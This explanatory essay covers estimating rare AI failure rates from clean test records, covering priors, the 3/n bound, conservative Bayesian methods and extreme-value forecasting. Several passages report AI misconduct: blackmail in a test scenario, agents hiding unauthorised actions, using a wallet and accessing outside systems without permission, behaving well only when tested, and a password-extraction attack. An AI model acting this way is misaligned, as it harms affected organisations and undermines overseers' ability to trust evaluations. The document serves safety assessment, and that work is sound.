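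| The same, but rates close to 0 or 1 are more plausible than middling ones | Jeffreys prior | 29% |
| The event may be impossible | Haldane's rule, half on "never" | 4% |
| The event can come at any time and will come eventually, and the observation period is not special | Time-invariant rule, or Gott's argument | 50% |
| The average wait is reliably 20 years, and nothing else is known | Maximum entropy | 39% |
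| No single prior is defensible | Walley's model with *s* = 1 | 0 to 50% |

The forecasts range from 4 to 50 percent on the same data, and the largest drop comes from allowing for the chance that the event is impossible. A forecaster should therefore first decide whether the event might be impossible, and use similar cases to justify the probability given to that. Under Haldane's rule, lowering this probability from 50 to 10 percent raises the forecast from 4 to 21 percent.

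If the event is certainly possible, the choice of prior next depends on whether the trials occur naturally or the forecaster has to define them. A chatbot query is a natural trial, but a year of waiting for an earthquake is only a unit the forecaster picked, so the time-invariant rule is better than Laplace's for earthquakes. Once the event has occurred at least a few times and the forecaster is unsure even of the rate's order of magnitude, the scale-invariant prior works without a virtual success. Martin and colleagues' method suits a tester who needs to limit how often a stated range of failure rates will be wrong and doesn't need a probability for the next run.

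These choices matter less as events accumulate. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that people who regard the same trials as exchangeable will, after a long enough record, expect future frequencies close to the observed one, almost whatever priors they started with. For an event with no occurrences on record, the simplest check is to run the calculation with two or three of the priors in the table. If the results differ enough to change a decision, symmetry is not enough to settle the question, and the forecaster needs information about the event itself. Sevilla and Erdil likewise advise that where similar past cases exist, a prior that uses them is better than their own rule.

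## Estimating a failure rate when testing has found no failures

Suppose a company runs a new AI agent 10,000 times in testing, sees no serious failure, and plans to deploy it for a million runs. What is the chance that at least one of the million will end in a serious failure?

The answer can be 99 percent or 0.01 percent, depending on the prior, even if the tests are a fair sample of real use, the runs are independent, the agent doesn't change, and the testers notice every failure.

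### The 3/n bound

An agent with a failure rate of *θ* gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *θ*)^*n*. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *θ*)^*n* = 0.05, so *θ* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 runs.

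The bound requires no prior. It means that an agent with a failure rate above 1 in 3,300 would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. It is easy to misread this as a 95 percent chance that the true rate is lower, but that claim would require a prior. The company also needs to know whether the rate is close to 1 in 3,300 or far below it, which the bound doesn't show. A rate at the bound would cause about 300 failures in a million runs, while a rate of one in a billion would probably cause none.

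### One clean record, several forecasts

With a uniform prior, the chance that the whole deployment is also clean is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1) = 10,001 / 1,010,001 = 0.0099,

where *m* is the million runs to come. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 99 percent.

Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability of *n* clean runs is close to 1/√(π*n*) when *n* is large. Dividing the probability of 1,010,000 clean runs by the probability of 10,000 gives

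√(10,000 / 1,010,000) = 0.0995,

so the chance of at least one failure is 90 percent.

If half of the prior is on "never fails" and the other half is uniform, as in Haldane's rule, the probability that the agent can fail at all is only 1/(*n* + 2), or 1/10,002, after the clean tests. Multiplying this by the 99 percent chance of a failure under the uniform prior gives a 0.0099 percent chance of a failure during deployment.

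The table adds two more priors and shows how probable each one made the clean tests before they took place.

| Prior | Chance of 10,000 clean tests | Chance of a failure in the next million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 90% |
| Half on "never", half uniform | 50% | 0.01% |
| Half on "exactly one in a million", half uniform | 50% | 63% |
| Half on "never", half spread evenly over each tenfold range from one in a billion up to 1 | 76% | 15% |

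The clean tests are evidence against the first two priors, under which such a record was very unlikely. But they aren't enough to choose among the last three, whose forecasts run from 0.01 to 63 percent. Those forecasts depend on how each prior spreads probability over failure rates far below 1 in 10,000, and an agent that fails once in a million runs was almost as likely to pass the tests as one that never fails.

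### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few testers could defend a complete prior over rates that low. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method from safety-critical software, the assessor states only one or two modest beliefs about the failure rate and then uses the worst prior consistent with them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to an underwater robot that turns valves.

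The assessor starts with a belief such as "I am 50 percent confident that this system will never fail in this way". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and they differ in how they distribute the other 50 percent across possible failure rates. The assessor then finds the prior that gives the highest expected failure rate after *n* clean tests. This worst-case prior provably puts all of the remaining belief on a single rate, *r*. The clean tests would nearly rule out a high *r*, and a tiny *r* would add little to the expected rate, so the worst value is in between, at roughly 1/*n*.

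If *q* is the share of belief on "never", the expected failure rate after *n* clean runs is less than

((1 − *q*)/*q*) × *r*(1 − *r*)^*n*,

and *r*(1 − *r*)^*n* is largest when *r* = 1/(*n* + 1). For large *n*, this makes the bound about 0.37 × (1 − *q*)/(*qn*).

With *q* at 50 percent and 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the next run fails is at most about 1 in 27,000. The prior in the table's third row, which also puts half on "never", gives 1 in 100 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from spreading the other half uniformly over possible failure rates, which the assessor never claimed to believe. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, the robot's true chance of a catastrophic failure on entering a dangerous state was 1 in 100,000. Starting from 90 percent confidence in "never", the method estimated 3.2 in 100,000 after 49 missions. That is about three times too high, but the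 method is intended to overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it.

To answer the company's question, we need the prior that gives the highest chance of a failure during the whole deployment, rather than on the next run. If we put half our belief on the agent never failing, the worst case puts the other half on a failure rate of about 1 in 190,000. An agent with that rate has a 95 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests and is almost certain to fail at least once in a million runs. The chance of a failure in deployment is then 48 percent. Before any tests, the worst case was 50 percent, so 10,000 tests without a failure have lowered it by two percentage points.

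A second belief helps more. If the assessor is also 90 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in a million, the worst case falls to 35 percent. But a belief of this kind does little alone. If someone believes only that the rate is 90 percent likely to be below 1 in 1,000, all of that 90 percent could lie just under that limit. No number of clean runs would then bring the worst-case estimate much below it.

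The method's weak point is that it still needs a justification for *q*, the prior probability that the failure never happens. Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence that the developers followed a strict industrial safety standard, but no standard for training language models supports a similar claim yet. The closest substitute is an argument like the one in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models, citing experience with earlier models, its training processes and its alignment tests. That argument supports "very unlikely" rather than "never", and it would justify a larger *q* only if such misalignment were the only possible cause of the failure.

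### Three million clean runs

The 3/*n* bound also gives the amount of testing needed to support a claim about a failure rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion.

Designers of flight-control software ran into this limit decades ago, when they aimed for about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing could not establish reliability at anything like that level, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Butler and Finelli also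 rejected the popular alternative of having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The failure rate calculated for the combined system is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as showing the target rate directly.

Carmakers face the same limit and still use redundancy to get round it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW built its safety case for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. Building the car first and then trying to prove it safe by driving it would take a large fleet and many years, which Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap". In their simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0,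 1 and 2 pedestrians. Laplace's rule puts their failure probabilities at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and the chance that at least two fail in the same encounter is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing only the whole car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same figure, a hundred times as much data.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this in their first analysis because a camera, a radar and a laser scanner work on different physical principles. An AI agent and its AI monitor may have much more in common, especially if one company trained both on similar data. If the agent misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, the monitor misses 1 percent of misbehaviour, and the two fail independently, there will be about one uncaught case in a million runs. If the monitor always misses the kind of misbehaviour the agent produces, there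 will be one in 10,000.

A large AI company could complete three million runs in a month, at 100,000 a day. The harder problem is that AI testing rarely meets the ideal conditions assumed so far.

### Tests unlike real use

A clean test record is evidence only about the kinds of input that were tested. Suppose one deployment run in 1,000 involves something the tests left out, such as a new tool, and the agent fails in 1 percent of those runs. A million runs would then include about ten failures, and 10,000 tests without that tool would reveal nothing about them.

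Tests can also overstate a failure rate, because testers often build scenarios to provoke a failure. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a test at a fictional company in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. The testers had left it few alternatives, so the result is little guide to how often it would happen in everyday use. Several later Claude models scored zero on the same test, but Anthropic warned that prior knowledge of the test might have affected the results. A zero on one scenario also doesn't establish a zero on others. In a follow-up with new scenarios, another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs of one simulation and hid 11 of them.

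Testers can also miss failures. If they catch only half, the upper bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*, or about 1 in 1,700 after 10,000 apparently clean runs. This is a practical worry when checking is automated. In one OpenAI case, a model took hospital data from a government site without authorisation, and according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, the AI system grading the task did not consistently flag it.

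### Models that behave differently when tested

More tests of the same kind can't expose a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Suppose a tester gives a 10 percent prior to such a model, 45 percent to one that fails once in 1,000 runs even when tested, and 45 percent to a safe one. 10,000 clean runs practically rule out the second model. The other two would both produce a clean record, so they share the second model's 45 percent in proportion to their priors, and the probability of a model that behaves well only during tests rises from 10 to 18 percent.

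The possibility that a model recognises when it is being tested has weakened real safety assessments. In March 2026, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive its alignment tests were, partly because the model might have recognised them as tests. It also noted that the tests had missed some minor misaligned behaviour and so might have missed more. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

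That record is useful evidence, because real use should expose a model that behaves well only in tests. But a few weeks of public use mostly reveal failures that someone would notice quickly. They are much weaker evidence about a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises, or one that does small amounts of damage that look like ordinary mistakes.

### Runs that fail together

In the 3/*n* bound, *n* is the number of independent runs. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 tasks run 100 times each, and a given task either always causes a failure or never does, the tests contain only 100 independent observations. The upper bound is then about 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. Most real cases fall between these extremes, so the tester has to estimate the effective number of independent runs.

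Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. These failures were clustered in the same way. One outside partner had built all four evaluations, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Clean runs with a correct configuration, however many, would have provided little evidence about what Claude does in that situation.

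If failures come in bursts, the forecast changes as well as the bound. A deployment is more likely to have no failures than you would expect from the average rate, but if it has one, it will probably have many.

### New versions

Developers usually change a system when a test reveals a serious failure. Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes the failure data obsolete, so the only data that apply to the current version contain no failures. They consider this a reason for caution, because standard methods give very optimistic estimates from such data.

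The record of a final test series can be misleading. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 test runs without a failure. If its developer responds to each failed series with a patch that has no effect and then starts again, the agent will need 2.7 series on average to pass. A report that mentions only the last series would show 10,000 runs and no failures. Anyone relying on it should therefore ask how many earlier series there were and what the developer changed between them.

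Starting from zero with each version would throw away useful information, though, since a new model often resembles the last one. A compromise is to count each old run as a fraction of a new one. If ten old runs are worth one new run, 10,000 clean runs of the previous version add 1,000 to the count. No formula gives this fraction, so evaluators have to judge how much the new version has changed.

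METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's August 2026 report still uses experience with earlier models as evidence, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic in February rated the chance that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low". In August it raised its rating to "low" and attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents.

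### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

A clean historical record raises a further problem if the failure would kill everyone, because anyone who looks back will find no such failures, whatever their true rate. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that it makes historical estimates of catastrophic risk too low. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*.

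An example shows the size of the disagreement. Suppose the yearly chance of a fatal catastrophe is either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, each with a prior of 50 percent, and 50 years pass without one. The chance of 50 safe years is 0.5 percent under the higher rate and 95 percent under the lower. Ordinary updating therefore reduces the probability of the higher rate to about 0.5 percent and puts next year's risk at 0.15 percent. Someone who applies the full correction for the shadow argues that surviving observers were bound to see a clean record under either rate, so the record is not evidence about which rate is true. The probability of the higher rate then stays at 50 percent, and next year's risk is about 5 percent.

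The case for ordinary updating seems stronger, at least for people who were alive when the 50 years began. They could have written down both rates in advance and predicted that, under the higher one, they would almost certainly be dead by the end. Their survival is much more likely under the lower rate, so it is evidence for that rate. The question is harder for the distant past, before anyone could make such a prediction, because the answer depends on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence.

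For AI the correction makes little difference so far, because the record is short. Even with ordinary updating, three years without a catastrophe would reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 42 percent. Most of the failures that testers look for, such as a deleted database, don't need the correction, because they leave plenty of people alive to report them.

### Counting the incidents of 2026

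In 2026 AI companies began to publish a fair number of real failures. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first cases that OpenAI released under a new disclosure framework in September. Four more followed in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By then OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents, according to Financiarul. In one from June, a model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet and used it without the owner's permission to buy something it needed for its task.

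We can't calculate a failure rate from the 19 incidents without knowing how many runs they came from. If they came from ten million runs, the rate is about 1 in 530,000, and if they came from ten billion, it is about 1 in 530 million. The count of incidents is also incomplete. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI had notified more than a hundred organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and expected to spend months reviewing around 50 petabytes of data. Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, but this doesn't show that the agents behaved better afterwards, because later incidents may not have been found yet. OpenAI found three of the four October cases only in August or September.

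Even so, one confirmed case shows that the failure can happen. Anyone forecasting whether OpenAI's agents will enter outside systems without permission can no longer use the prior of 0.01 percent, unless they can show that a later version is fundamentally different.

An estimated failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. After finding its four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of one incident per 120 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work, in which Claude may have had no chance to break into anything. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. That gives a rate of one per 47,000, about 2,600 times as high. The second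 rate is the better guide for someone about to run similar evaluations with internet access, though three incidents with a shared cause are weak evidence for any rate. The earlier search also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident.

### What METR's agreement rested on

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They called their review relatively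 lightweight, since it drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

Arguing that a model has limited capabilities avoids many of the problems with counting clean runs. The chance of a catastrophe in a run is the chance that the model attempts something catastrophic, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. General evidence about the model's abilities may show that an attempt is unlikely to succeed, even if testing gives only a poor estimate of how likely the model is to make one.

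Such an argument also stops holding as models improve. Suppose 10,000 clean tests show only that attempts occur in fewer than 3 in 10,000 runs, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. At that upper bound, a million runs carry a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. If the next model has the same test record and makes attempts no more often, but succeeds 1 time in 100, the chance over a million runs rises to 95 percent.

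## Extrapolating to failures rarer than any seen in testing

A test record that lists only passes and failures omits how likely each query was to fail. Two queries may both get a safe reply, although one would produce a harmful reply once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. If testers measure that chance for every query, even a test without failures shows how likely the riskiest queries were to fail and how fast the highest risk rises as queries are added. Hydrologists use a similar method to estimate the size of a 500-year flood from 50 years of river levels.

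If testers record only whether each run failed, the forecast for a million runs could be almost anything, depending on how the prior spreads belief over tiny failure rates. If they instead score how risky each query is, the forecast depends less on the prior and partly on an assumption about the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly queries become rarer as risk increases. Testers can at least partly check this assumption against the queries they have.

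### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

The method that Jones and colleagues published in February 2025 starts from each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the query produces a bad reply. A tester can estimate *p* by sampling hundreds of replies to the query and counting the bad ones. The tester can calculate the probability of one exact reply, however small, without repeated sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply.

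The next step turns each *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

A *p* of one in a million scores −2.63, one in 10,000 scores −2.22 and one half scores 0.37. Every score corresponds to a probability below 1, so extrapolating the scores can't produce an impossible probability.

Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. The method assumes that among the riskiest queries

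log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

and it finds *a* and *b* by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries is the score that one query in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* = 1/*n*, so

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.

(The original paper has log *n* − *b* here, which is a slip in the sign.)

Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a *p* of one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of one in 10,000. The line through those two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5. For a million queries, log *n* is 13.8, so *Q* is −1.00 and *p* is about 6.5 percent. A shortcut is to reduce −log *p* by a third for each further tenfold increase in queries, because it fell by a third between 100 and 1,000 queries and a straight line keeps that ratio constant.

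| Queries | −log₁₀ *p* for the riskiest | *p* for the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 0.79 | 16% |

Extrapolating log *p* itself would have failed here, because it would have continued the hundredfold rise at each step and reached an impossible probability of 100 at a million queries.

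Many other queries are nearly as risky as the riskiest one, and they add to the danger. If the model answers each of the million queries once, the line in this example implies a more than 70 percent chance of at least one bad reply, with one or two expected. A yes-or-no test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures, and the 3/*n* bound would then have allowed for up to 3,000 in the million.

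### Why a straight line

The support for the line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many values. If someone repeatedly draws a large number of independent scores and keeps only the highest each time, those maxima will, under fairly general conditions, follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the ordinary scores look like. In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a value *x* is

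1 − exp(−e^(−(*x*−*μ*)/*β*)),

where *μ* sets the location and *β* the spread. When *x* is large, this is practically equal to e^(−(*x*−*μ*)/*β*), and the logarithm of that is −*x*/*β* + *μ*/*β*, a straight line in *x*.

The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family, or that ten scores out of 1,000 lie far enough into the tail for the line to hold. Jones and colleagues argue for the line by analogy. A language model's prediction error falls as a power law with more training, and picking the worst of *n* queries is a little like optimising for *n* steps. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the line depends mostly on how well it forecasts.

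The forecast also depends heavily on a few scores. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries in the example had a *p* of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5 to 1.3 percent. If *p* were 1 in 3,200, the forecast would rise to 20 percent. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How the forecasts did

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four models were to give one specific harmful reply to each query. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, before its training as an assistant. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

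The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. For forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86 percent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

Jones and colleagues compared the straight line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. The baseline was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line.

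The difference was greater when they forecast how common high-risk queries would be. They counted a query as high-risk if its elicitation probability was above a threshold, such as 50 percent, and made forecasts only where such queries were too rare to appear in the test set. The straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the log-normal baseline's by a factor of 2,000 or more.

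The probability of one exact reply is convenient to measure, but a model can reveal the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword indicating that the model had revealed the information. In some cases, *p* was below 50 percent for every test query but above 50 percent for a query in the larger set. The forecasts predicted this in 75 percent of those cases.

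They also tested misaligned choices, using 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model's weights elsewhere. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. A model's answers to such questions may poorly predict what it does in a long task with real tools.

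All these deployments were simulations, at most about a thousand times as large as the test set, and their queries came from the same source as the test queries. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion deployment queries would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### When the line is wrong

A mathematical analysis in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that these forecasts are usually too high, even when the tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,001 query. By chance, that query will sometimes be rarer, such as one in 10,000, and sometimes more common, such as one in 300. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, the unusually rare draws lie further from the assumed position than the unusually common ones. The top score is therefore rarer, on average, than the method assumes, and the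 fitted line climbs too fast.

For a deployment 1,000 times as large as the test set, the resulting bias raises the forecast about as much as treating the deployment as nearly ten times its real size. If the riskiest deployed query really had a *p* of 6.5 percent, the biased forecast would be about 16 percent. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too high more often than too low. Overestimating is also the safer error, and testers can correct the bias on average by changing the rarity they assign to each of the top scores.

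If the tail curves, the forecast will be too high when scores far out in the tail climb more slowly than the line, and too low when they climb faster.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test set happens to lack a rare kind of query that a much larger deployment contains. The line is then fitted only to ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum built a small version of this problem by telling a language model never to reveal a password and then trying to extract it with prompts. About one prompt in 300 contained an attack optimised against that model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of more than 50. When the test prompts came only from the mildest kind of attempt and the deployment prompts from the others, the typical error rose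 to a factor of about 5,000.

The study also found underprediction in ordinary data. It used real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, to measure the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

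That result is hard to reconcile with the 34 percent rate of underestimates in the earlier tests. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a given substance from the same instruction, so the queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts. If so, the rate of underestimates would be higher than 34 percent on real traffic.

A forecaster therefore still needs a prior probability that the test set lacks a dangerous kind of query. Suppose the extrapolated line gives a 2 percent chance of a failure in deployment, and the forecaster assigns a 10 percent prior probability to the test set missing a kind of query that would almost certainly cause one. The overall chance of failure is then about 12 percent, most of it from the prior.

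Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. Common queries alone may give no way to predict the rare ones, but training can reshape the model's scores until the line used for forecasting fits them. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. However, an early version of the training made the forecasts more accurate partly by making the model less safe, and the highest leak probability rose from 11 percent to over 50 percent. When they blocked training signals that would raise a query's risk, the leak probability fell sharply.

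Training against a score can also make the score a worse measure of safety. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Testers can avoid some of this extrapolation by sampling from an altered system in which failures are common and then correcting for the alteration. This is called importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to the replies to a single query. They draw *k* replies from an unsafe version of the model and estimate the real model's elicitation probability as

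*p* ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ *P*(*x*)/*U*(*x*),

where the sum runs over the harmful replies *x*, *P*(*x*) is the chance that the real model would give that reply, and *U*(*x*) is the chance that the unsafe version would. If half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the real model, then *p* is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations as it generates text. They keep this version close to the original by blending the two models' predictions or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. Otherwise, a few replies with very large weights could dominate the estimate.

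They gave five open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it picked the most likely token at each step, but to 74 percent of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Importance sampling matched such brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

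The method works only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful reply that the real model can. If the unsafe version almost never produces one kind of harmful reply that the real model gives, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

An accurate estimate for one query is also of little use in predicting the risk from another. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. They therefore use importance sampling to estimate this probability for individual queries and extreme value theory to forecast the average and worst risk over untested queries.

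Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), mix the next-token scores of a model and an unsafe version of it in varying proportions, measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. If compliance is 10 percent when the original makes up 60 percent of the mixture, 1 percent at 70 and 0.1 percent at 80, it should be about 1 in 100,000 for the original alone. They tested the method on requests that a small model, Qwen 3 4B, had refused 100 times out of 100. The method matched ordinary sampling at distinguishing requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did, using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it beat importance sampling. The test shows that the method ranks requests well, which is easier than getting each probability right.

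### Searching over inputs

The problem is harder when only rare inputs cause the failure. In 2024, ARC, an AI alignment research group, studied how often randomly generated text would lead a very small language model to choose one particular next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, and each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that made the token more likely, gave the best estimates.

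ARC also pointed out that that search is hopeless if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. ARC therefore tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and estimating the probability from the distribution's tail. This did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

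Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also work with activations, and use multilevel splitting to break the rare event into steps. They find the activations that come closest to producing the token, generate more like them, keep the closest of those, and repeat. If one in ten is kept in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is one in a billion. They found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, a problem that multilevel splitting avoids.

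Splitting generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were considered about equally bad. When underestimates were considered much worse, ARC's activation method could do best because it tended to overestimate, so a developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

| Method | What it assumes | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the ten highest scores | The tail stays straight, and the test set contains every dangerous kind of query | Forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the test |
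| Importance sampling of replies | The unsafe version fails in all the ways the real model does | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Extrapolation from mixtures of two models | The logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line as the mixture approaches the original | Up to 30 times fewer runs |
| Importance sampling of inputs | A search can find inputs that trigger the failure | About 65,000 runs for events as rare as one in a billion |
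| Multilevel splitting | The fitted distribution of activations matches the real one | The search for a triggering input |

Most of these methods need access to the model's internals or its token probabilities, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies, and uses it to estimate the probability of extreme consumption of computing resources in ten open models and two leading commercial ones. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts further techniques from statistical physics and chemistry, where researchers have long had to estimate the rates of events too rare to simulate directly.

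Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during testing. A harmful text reply does little damage in a laboratory, but an agent with working tools could damage real systems. That is a reason to extrapolate from near misses, or to sample failures only where the agent can't reach those systems.

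## Using the history of technology to estimate the chance of a sudden jump

Testers can estimate failure rates only for models that exist. A sudden jump in capability would produce a model unlike any they have examined, so forecasters have looked at how often other technologies have improved suddenly. Most of the figures they use come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of case studies, extended until 2020, on ships, telegraphs, explosives and other technologies.

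### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers gathered around 90 suggestions of abrupt progress, some from readers answering a bounty and some from image searches for steep graphs. For the cases they pursued, they chose a metric with usable historical data, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. They then worked out the earlier rate of progress and how long the new advance would have taken at that rate.

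In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large.

For a metric that grows by a constant percentage *g* each year and suddenly becomes *R* times as large, the step is worth

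log *R* / log(1 + *g*)

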